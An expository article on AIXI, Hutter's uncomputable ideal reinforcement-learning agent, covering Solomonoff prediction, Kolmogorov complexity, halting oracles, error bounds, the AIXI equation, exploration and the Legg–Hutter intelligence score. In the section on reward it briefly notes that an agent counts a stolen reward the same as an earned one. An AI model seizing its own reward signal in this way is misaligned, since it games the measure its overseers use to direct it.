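# AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent, and what hypercomputation would change

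## What AIXI is and the ideas it rests on

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. The agent at first assumes only that some computer program could produce its surroundings. It considers every such program, gives shorter ones more weight, drops those that its experience contradicts, and picks the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the remaining programs. The definition fits in one equation, but no ordinary computer can carry it out.

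People who study advanced AI care about AIXI mainly because it suggests that with unlimited computing power we could build a superintelligence but would still not know how to make it safe. Yudkowsky (2015), who writes on the risks of AI, presented AIXI as a way to build an evil superintelligence from unlimited computing power and one page of Python code. On this view, we already have a short description of a superhumanly intelligent agent and lack only the computation to run it. But according to *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, nobody knows how to write a program that would be a nice AI even on an impossibly large computer.

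The same article attaches substantial conditions to the first half of the claim. The agent has unlimited computing power, but the environment does not. The agent never modifies itself. A wall separates it from the world, and only sensory information and motor commands pass through. It aims to maximise a reward signal that arrives with the rest of its input. Without the wall, the agent could drop an anvil on its own head, and nobody has a solution for that case at any level of computing power. The claim "solved, apart from the computing" therefore holds at most for an agent that stands outside its world.

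*Unbounded analysis* means working out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before looking for an efficient solution. Chess is the usual example of why this is useful even when nobody can run the resulting program. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe, writing about a supposed chess-playing automaton, argued that no arrangement of gears could ever play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly by searching every line of legal moves to its end. The search is finite, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but it is far too large for any real machine. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what the work consisted of.

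Most problems in life, though, lack the exact rules of chess. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but driving a car no easier, because nobody has precisely defined the problem of driving. He offered AIXI as a precise definition of the problem of intelligence in general.

### The agent, its environment and its reward

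AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), a doctoral thesis written under Hutter, explains the setting with a coin game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins. Before the coins settle, the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise.

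The player is the agent, and the call is its action. The way the coins fall is the observation, and the dollar (or the lack of one) is the reward. Observation and reward together make up a percept, which is everything the agent receives in one step. The environment is whatever takes in the call and returns the percept each round, so it includes the coins, the toss and the payout.

With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so calling one earns 50 cents a round on average. Either of the other calls earns 25. "Always call one" is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and percepts. If the coins are bent so that each lands heads 80% of the time, this policy is no longer a good one, because calling two wins 64% of the rounds and calling one wins only 32%. A player who does not know the bias does better with a policy that counts heads and changes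 the call as evidence comes in. Like this player, AIXI does not know in advance how its environment behaves, and its only evidence is the history so far.

What the environment does next can also depend on the whole history. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the current state of the world contains everything relevant to what happens next. Legg and Hutter drop this assumption, so the environment can include an opponent who remembers how you played last week. Legg thinks that, with a little imagination, the framework covers tasks such as landing an aeroplane or writing a prize-winning novel.

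AIXI's goal is specified through the reward. Hutter reasoned that people would eventually be the agent's environment and would want to tell it what is good, rather than have it tell them. But the formalism contains only the reward's numerical value, so a reward adds the same amount to the total whether the agent earns it as intended or steals it.

The timing of rewards also matters. Legg compares two agents. The first finds a reward of 0.5 at once and collects it in every round. The second averages 0.1 for 90 rounds while it looks for something better, then collects 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 50 to 19; after 1,000 it trails by 500 to 919. Which agent is better depends on how much future rewards count, and discounting specifies this by multiplying each reward by a weight that depends on the round. In the most common version, the weight for round n is αⁿ, where α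 is between 0 and 1 and a higher α means a more patient agent. As a fraction of the maximum possible discounted total, the first agent then scores 0.5 and the second 0.1 + 0.9α⁹⁰. The scores are equal when α⁹⁰ is 4/9, which makes α about 0.991, and the second agent scores higher when α is above that value.

The theory does not specify α. Hutter describes AIXI as having no adjustable parameters, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) more accurately calls it "nearly parameter-free". The designer must still choose the discount and the computer on which the candidate programs run.

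### Programs and their lengths

A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write and where to move next. This simple device can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can. A universal Turing machine can run every program, because it can imitate any other Turing machine step by step from a description of it. Legg notes that a real computer would be technically equivalent to a universal Turing machine if it had infinite memory and never broke down.

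Programs for such a machine are strings of bits, and their length gives a measure of simplicity. Legg's example is a C program that prints the digit 1 for ever. It takes 28 characters, or 224 bits at eight bits a character. He estimates that a program for the digits of π, which also go on for ever, would be at least ten times as long.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million 1s has very low complexity. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program that produces it is much shorter than one that lists every toss. AIXI's preference for simple explanations rests on this measure. Its starting beliefs come from Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives a program of n bits weight 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for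 each bit.

The length of an object's shortest program can depend on the programming language, but the difference is bounded because any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed size. If the interpreters between two machines take at most 2,000 bits, switching machines changes no object's complexity by more than 2,000 bits. That hardly matters for an object whose complexity runs to millions of bits, but it can matter a great deal for one whose shortest program has 200 bits.

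A worse defect of Kolmogorov complexity, which AIXI inherits, is that no program can compute it in general. To find the shortest program for a string, one would run all the short candidates and see which of them print it. Some finish quickly, but others keep running, and any of those might eventually print the string or might never do so. The shortest length found so far can only decrease as more candidates finish, and there is no general way to tell when it has reached the minimum.

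### The halting problem

No program can always tell which of the slow candidates will ever stop. Deciding this for every program is the halting problem, and there is a short proof that no program solves it.

Suppose that a program H did. Given the text of any program P and any input, H always finishes and correctly outputs whether P would stop on that input. We could then use H to write another program, D. When D receives the text of a program P, it runs H to check whether P stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no.

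D can then run on its own text. If D stops, H must have output no, wrongly predicting that D would run forever. If D runs forever, H must have output yes, which is also wrong. Either way, H is wrong about D, so no program can always predict correctly whether a program will stop.

If a program stops, anyone can find that out by running it for long enough. But no general method can confirm, for every program that never stops, that it never will.

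A halting oracle is an imagined device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. The proof does not rule it out, because the oracle is not a program and D could not contain a copy of it. With such a device, a simple procedure finds the Kolmogorov complexity of a string. It goes through the programs from shortest to longest, skips those the oracle identifies as never stopping, and runs each of the others until it stops. The first to print the string is the shortest program that does so. A hypercomputer is any machine that computes something no Turing machine can, and the standard example is a computer with a halting oracle.

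Programs that can consult the oracle may also run forever, and the same argument, with the oracle available to both H and D, shows that no such program can decide which of them will stop. Deciding that takes a stronger oracle, programs that use the stronger oracle need a still stronger one, and so on. Arbital's *Hypercomputer*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, describes all such machines as thought experiments and as exceptionally unlikely to exist in the physical universe. Yudkowsky says that running AIXI would take a "high-level" halting oracle.

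### From Solomonoff to the 2020s

The theory began in 1964, when Ray Solomonoff asked how to predict the next bit of a sequence without knowing anything about its source. His method combines the predictions of every program that fits the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. The predictor only observes, so its forecasts have no effect on what comes next. Legg compares it to someone who forecasts the movements of the planets, or who forecasts the stock market without enough money to move it.

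Hutter extended the idea to agents that act. If an agent knew its environment, which the literature writes as μ, decision theory would already name the best policy: the one with the highest expected discounted reward in μ. Write that expected reward as V(π, μ), where π is the policy. A real agent does not know μ. Solomonoff had faced the same gap in prediction and had filled it with a weighted mixture of all the candidates, and Hutter did likewise. He put in the place of μ the universal mixture ξ, the sum of all environments in AIXI's class with each weighted by its simplicity:

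AIXI = the policy π that makes V(π, ξ) as large as possible.

The line is short because ξ carries nearly all the content, and ξ is also where the uncomputability comes in.

Hutter followed the 2000 paper with a book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in 2005. Legg wrote his 2008 thesis partly to explain the theory to readers who found Hutter's mathematics difficult. The thesis also turned AIXI into a measure of intelligence, which scores any agent by the average reward it would collect over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes forceful theoretical arguments, supported by "partial proofs", that AIXI is the most intelligent general-purpose agent. That is a fair description of the case, and more modest than some of the slogans. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial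 Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a 500-page undergraduate textbook that includes working code for small approximations.

The theory's most prominent recent appearance is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that places machine intelligence on a scale. Artificial general intelligence, at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, is partway up. Artificial superintelligence is higher and must outperform large organisations of human experts. AIXI is the endpoint, which real systems can approach but never reach.

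AIXI reaches that position by definition, because the scale is the Legg–Hutter score and AIXI is the agent that maximises it. The substantive question is whether an average over all computable environments is the right measure of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that it may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this particular world. Hutter and Legg co-wrote that report, so it is not an outside endorsement. The report also says that modern AI does not owe its progress mainly to this theory, which matches Legg's 2008 finding that no scaled-down version had entered mainstream use.

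### What AIXI is not

AIXI is a theoretical ideal, not a design that an engineer could build. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which limits what every engine can do but doesn't explain how to build one. Some algorithms approach AIXI from below, and more computing power is guaranteed to improve them. However, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each equal gain in intelligence.

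AIXI is a learning procedure that begins with no data, not a trained model, and people often overlook this when they compare it with chatbots. It corresponds to a language model's architecture together with the training algorithm. Comparing it with a finished model would require first giving AIXI the same training data. Even then, Genewein and colleagues allow that a large neural network might score higher on a particular benchmark, because a specialised method can beat a general one on the tasks it is designed for. AIXI is guaranteed an advantage only as the range of tasks grows very wide.

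AIXI is not a theory of human thought either. Hutter sets aside creativity, language and other familiar aspects of intelligence because he thinks most, if not all, of them amount to maximising some measure of success. His theory ranks policies by the reward they would collect and doesn't describe what happens inside the agent. In Legg's framework, the agent could be a person pressing keys on a keyboard or a program that takes its actions from the successive digits of √e.

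## How AIXI predicts by weighing every program that fits the data

Before AIXI picks an action, it predicts what each possible action would lead to. It uses Solomonoff's method, which is easier to follow without actions, as a way of predicting the next bit of a sequence. AIXI's mixture ξ works the same way, except that its programs also read the agent's actions.

### From programs to probabilities

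Imagine a universal Turing machine that reads its program from one tape, writes its output on another, and can never erase what it has written. Instead of a program, we feed it the results of coin tosses. Most random programs produce nothing of interest, but a few produce output that begins with a particular string x. Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the probability that this happens. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write it as a sum:

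M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is minimal if removing any bits from its end would stop it from producing x. If the sum weren't restricted to minimal programs, it would count the same program many times, each time with different useless bits added to the end. A minimal program of ten bits contributes its usual weight of 2⁻¹⁰.

The probability that the symbol a follows the string x is M(xa)/M(x). Here M(x) is the total weight of the programs that print x, and M(xa) is the weight of those that go on to print a. Programs that contradict the data contribute to neither sum, so there is no separate learning step.

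The fractions for 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than one at each step because some programs print x and then stop, or run for ever without printing another bit. These programs count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so M is a semimeasure and not an ordinary probability measure. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter divides each fraction by the sum of the two so that they add up to one.

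Admitting only programs that keep printing forever would be tidier, but no program can pick them all out, for much the same reason that no program solves the halting problem. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, therefore regards the missing probability mainly as a formal necessity. Some writers have read it as the chance that the universe ends, but he doubts this because the bits of the sequence could encode the end of the universe like any other event.

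M is a sum over deterministic programs and ξ is a mixture of environments that may be random, but the two agree up to a constant factor. The mixture covers every *lower semicomputable* semimeasure, meaning one that a computer can approximate from below with estimates that never decrease. Each semimeasure ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity. Each ν describes the output of some machine that reads coin tosses. The universal machine can imitate that machine after reading a description of it, so M contains ν with a weight that depends on the description's length. M is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so the mixture also contains M. Sterkenburg gives an exact version of this result, in which trying every universal machine produces the same collection of priors as trying every computable set of mixture weights.

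### A worked example

Suppose there are only three hypotheses, with program lengths invented for this example, and the first eight bits of the sequence are all 1s.

| Hypothesis | Length | Starting weight | Probability of eight 1s | Weight after eight 1s | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 10 bits | 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
| Eight 1s, then 0s | 20 bits | 2⁻²⁰ | 1 | 2⁻²⁰ | 0 |
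| Fair coin | 12 bits | 2⁻¹² | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻²⁰ | ½ |

Multiplying the new weights by 2²⁰ turns them into 1,024, 1 and 1, which add up to 1,026. The probability that the ninth bit is 1 is then

(1,024 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × ½) / 1,026 = 1,024.5 / 1,026 ≈ 0.9985.

"Always 1" and "eight 1s, then 0s" fit the data equally well, so only their lengths affect their relative weight. "Always 1" is ten bits shorter, which gives it 1,024 times the weight. The fair coin started with a quarter of the weight of "always 1", and its weight halved with every bit observed.

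If the ninth bit is 0, "always 1" is ruled out. "Eight 1s, then 0s" keeps its weight of 1 and the coin's weight falls to ½, so the forecast switches from 1 to 0. The tenth bit is 0 with probability 2/3 + 1/6, or 5/6.

The coin also shows how deterministic programs can stand in for a random source. In the sum for M, the fair coin is a 12-bit program that copies the rest of its input tape to the output. To print eight 1s, it needs eight more input bits, all 1s. That makes a 20-bit program with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, as in the table.

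### How much error is possible

Write μ for the true source, meaning the probabilities with which the next bit really comes out. The error at each step is the difference between the probability that M gives to a 1 and the probability that μ gives to it. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that, for any computable μ, the expected total of the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most

(ln 2)/2 × K(μ) + a constant.

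(Rathmanner and Hutter give a limit twice as large, because their sum counts the error on 0 and the error on 1 separately.)

M is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which comes from μ, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x), up to a constant factor. The surprise of a prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came. Multiplying the probabilities of successive bits gives the probability of the whole string, so adding the surprises gives minus the logarithm of that probability. M's total surprise can therefore exceed μ's by at most K(μ) × ln 2, plus a constant. At each step, the squared error is at most half of the expected excess surprise, and adding over all steps gives the bound.

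For a source with a complexity of one million bits, the limit on total squared error is about 350,000. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the predictor could be wrong by 0.1 on nearly 35 million bits before reaching the limit. Because the total is finite, though, the errors must shrink towards zero in the long run.

The bound does not limit the error of any single prediction. If "eight 1s, then 0s" is the true source in the worked example, the errors, each measured as 1 minus the probability given to the correct bit, add up to about 1.6 over the whole sequence. Almost 1.0 of this comes from the ninth bit, when the forecast is most confident after eight good predictions. A very complex source can behave simply for years and then change, and the theorem does not determine when.

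Rathmanner and Hutter give a formula for predicting the next bit after a long run of 1s. After n 1s, the probability of a 0 is roughly 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. K(n) is the complexity of the number n, so the probability does not fall steadily as n grows. A 0 is more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a program that switches to 0 at a round number is shorter. Both probabilities are tiny, and Rathmanner and Hutter defend this odd result by arguing that simple numbers matter more often in the world.

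The bound also applies only to an average over everything the source might produce. A fair coin gives eight 1s in a row once in 256 attempts, and the predictor in the worked example would then put 0.9985 on another 1 when the right figure is 0.5. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) uses the same pair, a fair coin and an endless run of 1s, to study how large the error can get in unlucky cases. Very large total errors are very rare, however. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that, for a closely related measure of total error, the probability of exceeding its limit by more than c is at most e^(−c/2). For an excess of 20, that is less than 1 in 20,000.

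The limit on the predictor's remaining total error depends on what the data have already revealed. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a source that endlessly repeats one complicated image of a million bits. The limit is enormous at the start but very small after one complete view of the image, because a short program can then describe the rest of the sequence as copies of what came before. If the future is going to be quite unlike the past, the limit stays almost as high as it was at the beginning. The limit therefore depends on how closely the future resembles the past, but the theorem does not require the assumption of resemblance that Hume thought inductive reasoning needed.

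People often care more about the number of wrong guesses than about squared differences between probabilities, and Solomonoff's bound does not determine that number. In a hypothetical case from Hutter, someone who knows μ guesses wrongly with probability 1/n² at step n, while the universal predictor does so with probability 1/n. The squared differences and the informed guesser's expected errors both have finite totals, but the universal predictor would keep making errors forever.

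Hutter proved that this cannot happen. If the informed guesser makes E errors on average, the universal predictor makes at most

E + H + √(2EH), where H is at most K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant.

The excess grows no faster than the square root of E, so the total is E + O(√E). For a source of 1,000 bits, H is about 693 if we ignore the constant. By the time the informed guesser has made a million errors, the universal predictor has made at most 38,000 more, or 3.8%. At 100 million errors, the excess is at most 373,000, or under 0.4%. On a computable sequence with no randomness, E is zero and the universal predictor makes only finitely many mistakes.

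These figures are for predictors that guess each bit at random, with the probability they assign to it. They make more errors than predictors that always choose the more likely bit. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, calling heads on a random 80% of the tosses is wrong 32% of the time, while calling heads every time is wrong only 20% of the time. A bound of the same order holds for predictors that always choose the more likely symbol, and *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends it to sequences with more than two symbols.

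### The choice of machine

Program lengths, and therefore predictions, depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. The interpreter argument behind the invariance theorem, which limits how much Kolmogorov complexity can differ between machines, also limits this dependence. If one machine can run the other's programs through an interpreter of c bits, its M(x) is at least 2^(−c) times the other's for every string x. An interpreter of 2,000 bits adds at most about 700 to the limit on total squared error, however long the sequence is.

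But c has no upper limit. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string, however complex, some universal machine has a one-bit program that prints it. If a machine took 20 bits for "always 1" and 10 for "eight 1s, then 0s" in the earlier three-hypothesis example, the probability of another 1 after the same eight 1s would be 1.5/1,026, or about 0.0015, instead of 0.9985. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix the data first and then choose the two machines, the ratio between the probabilities they give can be as large as we like.

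Rathmanner and Hutter reply that such a machine is absurd because someone would have to build the answer into it beforehand. They propose using only natural machines, meaning those with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. This would rule out the extreme cases, but nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and they concede that choosing the most natural one would be circular. They think the exact choice matters little as long as the machine is intuitively natural. This is reasonable when there is a lot of data, but it leaves "natural" without a rigorous definition.

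Their more practical reply is to use more data. Predictions from a string of eight bits depend heavily on the choice of machine, but nobody predicts from so little. We could put everything we already know, up to the whole of science, in front of the sequence and predict how the combined string continues. With so much data, an ordinary difference between machines should have little effect. Rathmanner and Hutter go further and say that predictions become independent of the machine as the sequence grows. That holds with probability one when the source is computable, but not for every sequence. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

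Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds a conflict between two common defenses of M. Defenders answer the complaint that M is uncomputable by saying that we can use computable approximations, and the complaint that M depends on the choice of machine by saying that the predictions converge in the end. But computable approximations do not always converge with one another, so anyone who relies on them loses the convergence that was supposed to make the choice of machine harmless.

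When a pure predictor's data comes from a computable source, a badly chosen machine adds only a limited amount of error. The harm to AIXI could be greater, because its predictions determine its actions and its actions determine what it observes.

### Whether simplicity deserves its weight

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that Solomonoff's method solves the problem of induction, the question of what justifies conclusions about the unobserved based on what we have observed. They see the method as combining two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the evidence, and M gives every computable hypothesis some weight. Occam's razor favours the simplest theory, and M gives that theory the most.

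The preference for simpler programs can be derived from an assumption that seems neutral, which is that all programs of some great length ℓ are equally likely. A program that needs only n bits can have anything in the remaining ℓ − n places, so it accounts for 2^(ℓ−n) of the programs of length ℓ. Shorter programs therefore get more weight, even though simplicity was not assumed to make a program more likely.

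The neutrality is only partial, because the choice of machine determines which programs are short. Rathmanner and Hutter show that predictions also depend on which possibilities are treated as equally likely. Suppose someone draws 1,000 balls from an urn of black and white balls. If every possible number of black balls is equally likely, a count near 500 is no more likely than one near 200, but if every possible sequence of draws is equally likely, a count near 500 is almost certain. They report that the universal prior approximately avoids this conflict, though the approximation again holds only up to constants.

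The case for M is stronger when it is compared with older methods. Laplace's rule of succession assumes that all possible biases of a coin are equally likely, and after eight 1s it gives another 1 a probability of 9/10. But the same assumption gives every exact bias a probability of zero, including the hypothesis that every bit will be 1, and no amount of evidence can raise it. A scientist using this method could never come to believe that all ravens are black. M gives such a hypothesis a starting probability above zero, which can approach 1 as more black ravens are observed.

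The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over all possible data sets. Rathmanner and Hutter reject this way of averaging because it treats random data as no less likely than orderly data, while the world we observe is full of order. They mention image compressors that work by finding repeated patterns, and a study that found simple numbers to be especially common on the internet. These examples are good evidence that some preference for structure helps prediction, but weaker evidence for measuring structure by program length on a universal machine. In simpler systems, patterns with low complexity can also have low probability. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) reports a prediction accuracy of only 63% in one such case, and concludes that this somewhat weakens the argument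 for simpler hypotheses in the physical world.

Sterkenburg objects that the convergence theorem does not depend on simplicity. The proof requires only that M give the true source some positive weight, so any other set of positive weights would also work. He adds that the universal machine's random input need not come from coin tosses. Many other computable random sources would produce the same collection of priors, but without the neat link between probability and program length.

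That seems right about convergence in the limit. It matters less for speed, which depends on the size of the weight, because the bound on total error is proportional to the logarithm of one over the weight of the true source. The weights of infinitely many hypotheses must add up to no more than one, so almost all of them must be tiny, and we need some way to choose which hypotheses get the larger ones. Rathmanner and Hutter say that no other reasonable prior gives much better bounds than the universal one. But that claim holds only up to a constant that depends on the machine, so a defender of simplicity still has to argue that our world's sources have short programs on the chosen machine.

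In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. Putnam thought a universal method of induction should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements. Given any computable predictor, a program can run it on the sequence so far, append a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

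M detects every computable pattern, so M cannot be computable. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), Solomonoff showed that any other distribution with his convergence property must also be incomputable.

A computer can approximate M(x) from below, but Sterkenburg gives a short proof that it cannot approximate M's predictions in this way. A prediction is a ratio of two values of M, and the ratio can fall as well as rise as the estimates of those values improve. Suppose that a computer could approximate from below the probability that the next symbol is 1. It could then write 1s until the estimate passes one half, write a 0, and repeat. The estimate always passes one half eventually, because a sequence that ends in unbroken 1s is computable and M's predictions converge on it. The whole sequence is computable too,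 but each 0 comes when M assigns a 1 a probability above one half, so the predictions never converge, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method. He also questions whether sources must be computable, since limits on what we can compute need not be limits on nature. Rathmanner and Hutter have a strong answer to this second point. They show that if some computable predictor does well on an uncomputable source, M does nearly as well.

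Defenders of Solomonoff's predictor M answer the objection that it is incomputable by calling it a gold standard, to be approximated rather than run. They point out that nobody can search the whole game of chess either, and they see little practical difference between a calculation that would take longer than the age of the universe and one that no computer can finish. Sterkenburg replies that every computable predictor approximates M for some universal machine and some time limit, so the advice to approximate M doesn't rule out any of them. Chess differs in this respect because its rules fix what perfect play is, and a program that searches deeper is working towards that. Someone who sets out to approximate M must first choose a universal machine, and in doing so decides which patterns to favour while data are scarce.

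## How AIXI chooses actions, and in what sense it is optimal

Unlike a pure predictor, AIXI chooses actions, and it does so by considering every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards over the rest of its lifetime.

### The AIXI equation

Number the steps of the agent's life from 1 to m. At step k the agent takes the action aₖ and receives the percept eₖ, which includes the reward rₖ. In a form equivalent to Hutter's, AIXI's action at step k is

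arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) { (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2^(−length of q) }

The symbol in brackets after each Σ or max is the one that varies, and "arg max" means the action that makes the expression after it as large as possible. The last sum runs over every program q that returns the percepts e₁ to eₘ when it receives the actions a₁ to aₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost sum is computed for the agent's real history followed by one imagined continuation, which has an action and a percept for every step up to m. It adds the weights of the programs that would have produced exactly those percepts in response to those actions. The total is the weight that the universal mixture ξ gives to this continuation.

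That weight multiplies the total reward in the continuation. The calculation then works backwards from the last step. For each possible final action, it adds up the results over all the percepts that could follow, and it keeps the action with the largest sum. It does the same for the step before, assuming that the agent will make the best choice at the last step, and so on back to the present. The sums, which average over percepts the agent cannot control, alternate with the maxima over its actions because the agent will have seen each percept before it chooses the next action.

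Hutter leaves out the division that would turn these weights into probabilities, because dividing every option's value by the same number doesn't change which one is largest.

A chess program searches a similar tree, but it takes a minimum where AIXI takes a sum, because it assumes the opponent will find the best reply. Hutter points out that this assumption is right only against a rational opponent. A player who has noticed an opponent's weaknesses can do better by exploiting them, and an agent that averages over the likely replies should be able to do so.

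With only two actions and two percepts, each step can go four ways, and 20 steps can go about a trillion ways. That search is huge but finite. However, no computer can finish the innermost sum, which runs over infinitely many programs.

### How far ahead to look

The equation needs a last step, m. If we know how long the agent will run, we can set m to that number. Usually we don't know this, because how long people keep a system running depends on how well it works.

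Discounting removes the need for a last step. If the reward at step n has weight αⁿ, with 0 < α < 1, the weights have a finite total and the far future hardly counts. The *effective horizon* is the number of steps that contain nearly all of the remaining weight. For α = 0.99, the next 459 steps contain 99% of it, however long the agent has been running. Hutter dislikes this weighting because any choice of α introduces an arbitrary time scale. If step n has weight 1/n² instead, about half of the remaining weight at step k falls in the next k steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Hutter compares this to the way people aged k years rarely plan for more than the next k. He prefers to give step n a weight of 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. The effective horizon then grows faster than any computable function.

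Simply letting m go to infinity can lead to absurd behaviour. Hutter imagines a job in which √l days of work in a row earn l days of holiday. Each day of holiday brings a reward of 1, and work brings none. An agent that lives for 110 days should work for 10 and then rest for 100, for a total reward of 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would bring only about 73. But an agent with no last day, even if it knows these rules perfectly, can always earn a longer holiday by working a little more first, so it works for ever and its total reward is zero.

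### Why planning leads to exploration

A learning agent must decide when to use what it knows and when to try something new. Many learning algorithms handle this with a separate rule, such as a bonus for novelty. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI needs no such rule, because its planning calculation already counts the higher expected reward that useful information leads to later.

Suppose that a safe action pays 0.5 at every step. The agent has never tried the other action, which pays 1 every time with probability 0.1 and otherwise always pays 0. A single try reveals which. If n steps remain, the safe action brings a total of 0.5n. Trying the other action first gives

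0.1 × n + 0.9 × 0.5 × (n − 1) = 0.55n − 0.45.

With probability 0.1, the agent finds a better action and uses it for all n steps. With probability 0.9, it loses one step and returns to the safe action. The expected total from trying the other action exceeds the safe action's 0.5n when 0.05n > 0.45, or n > 9. With ten steps left, the expected total is 5.05 if the agent tries the other action and 5 if it doesn't. With nine left, the totals are equal, and with fewer, the agent should keep taking the safe action. If trying the other action is worthwhile, the agent should do so immediately, because a discovery is worth more when more steps remain.

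The order of the maxima and sums in the equation makes this happen. If the agent had to fix all its actions in advance, it could plan to try the new action once and then play safe, for an expected total of 0.1 + 0.5(n − 1), which is less than the 0.5n it would get by playing safe throughout. Trying the new action is worthwhile only because the agent chooses its second action after seeing the result of the first.

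The same calculation works for other probabilities. If the new action succeeds with probability p, the agent should try it when n is more than (1 − p)/p, the odds against success. AIXI gets these odds from program lengths. If the two possibilities correspond to two programs, and the program in which the action succeeds is ten bits longer, the odds against success are 1,024 to 1, so the agent should try the action only if more than 1,024 steps remain. Each further bit doubles this number, which passes a million at 20 bits. The choice of universal machine determines the program lengths, so it can also determine whether the agent ever tries the action.

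### What Hutter proved and what he expected

By definition, no agent has a higher expected reward under ξ than AIXI, although a specialised agent can do better in a particular environment. Hutter compares this with standard practice in statistics. Someone who knows nothing about a set of slot machines may assume that all winning probabilities are equally likely and then play to maximise expected winnings. Statisticians widely regard that strategy as optimal, although it depends on the assumption.

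Like Solomonoff's predictions, AIXI's converge if the true environment is computable. In terms of reward, the value AIXI expects from its own policy converges to the policy's true value (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*). The guarantee covers only the actions AIXI takes. If the agent in the example above never tries the second action, it can predict the results of the safe action perfectly while remaining wrong about the second forever.

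In 2007 Hutter expected AIXI to be *universally optimal*, meaning that no other program could solve or learn problems significantly faster. He treated this claim as still needing support and gave two examples that show why it would be hard to prove.

The first example has two possible environments. In one, taking action 0 first gives a reward of 1 forever ("heaven"), and taking action 1 first gives a reward of 0 forever ("hell"). In the other, the outcomes are swapped. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and either first action leads to hell in one of them, so no agent can do well in both.

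The second example shows that bounds based on complexity, though very useful for prediction, are nearly useless for action. Only one of about a million actions earns a reward, and each mistake rules out just one candidate. In the worst case, any agent must therefore fail about a million times, even though 20 bits are enough to specify the right action. A Solomonoff predictor makes only about 20 mistakes on a fixed sequence with a complexity of 20 bits, because each mistake eliminates half of the remaining weight.

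Hutter proved a strong result for narrower classes of environments. If some policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every environment of a class, so does an agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture of only those environments. This result covers slot machines, repeated games and many other standard problems, but not AIXI, because AIXI's class includes both of the heaven-and-hell environments.

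### The Legg–Hutter intelligence score

Legg and Hutter proposed to measure intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For a policy π, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν), over all environments ν in the class.

Here w(ν) is the environment's weight in ξ, and V(π, ν) is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Υ(π) therefore equals V(π, ξ), which AIXI maximises.

No policy can score exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives a reward of 0. An agent that uses AIXI's calculation to minimise reward gets the lowest score. Leike and Hutter note that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high. With a suitably symmetric prior, an agent that acts at random scores ½.

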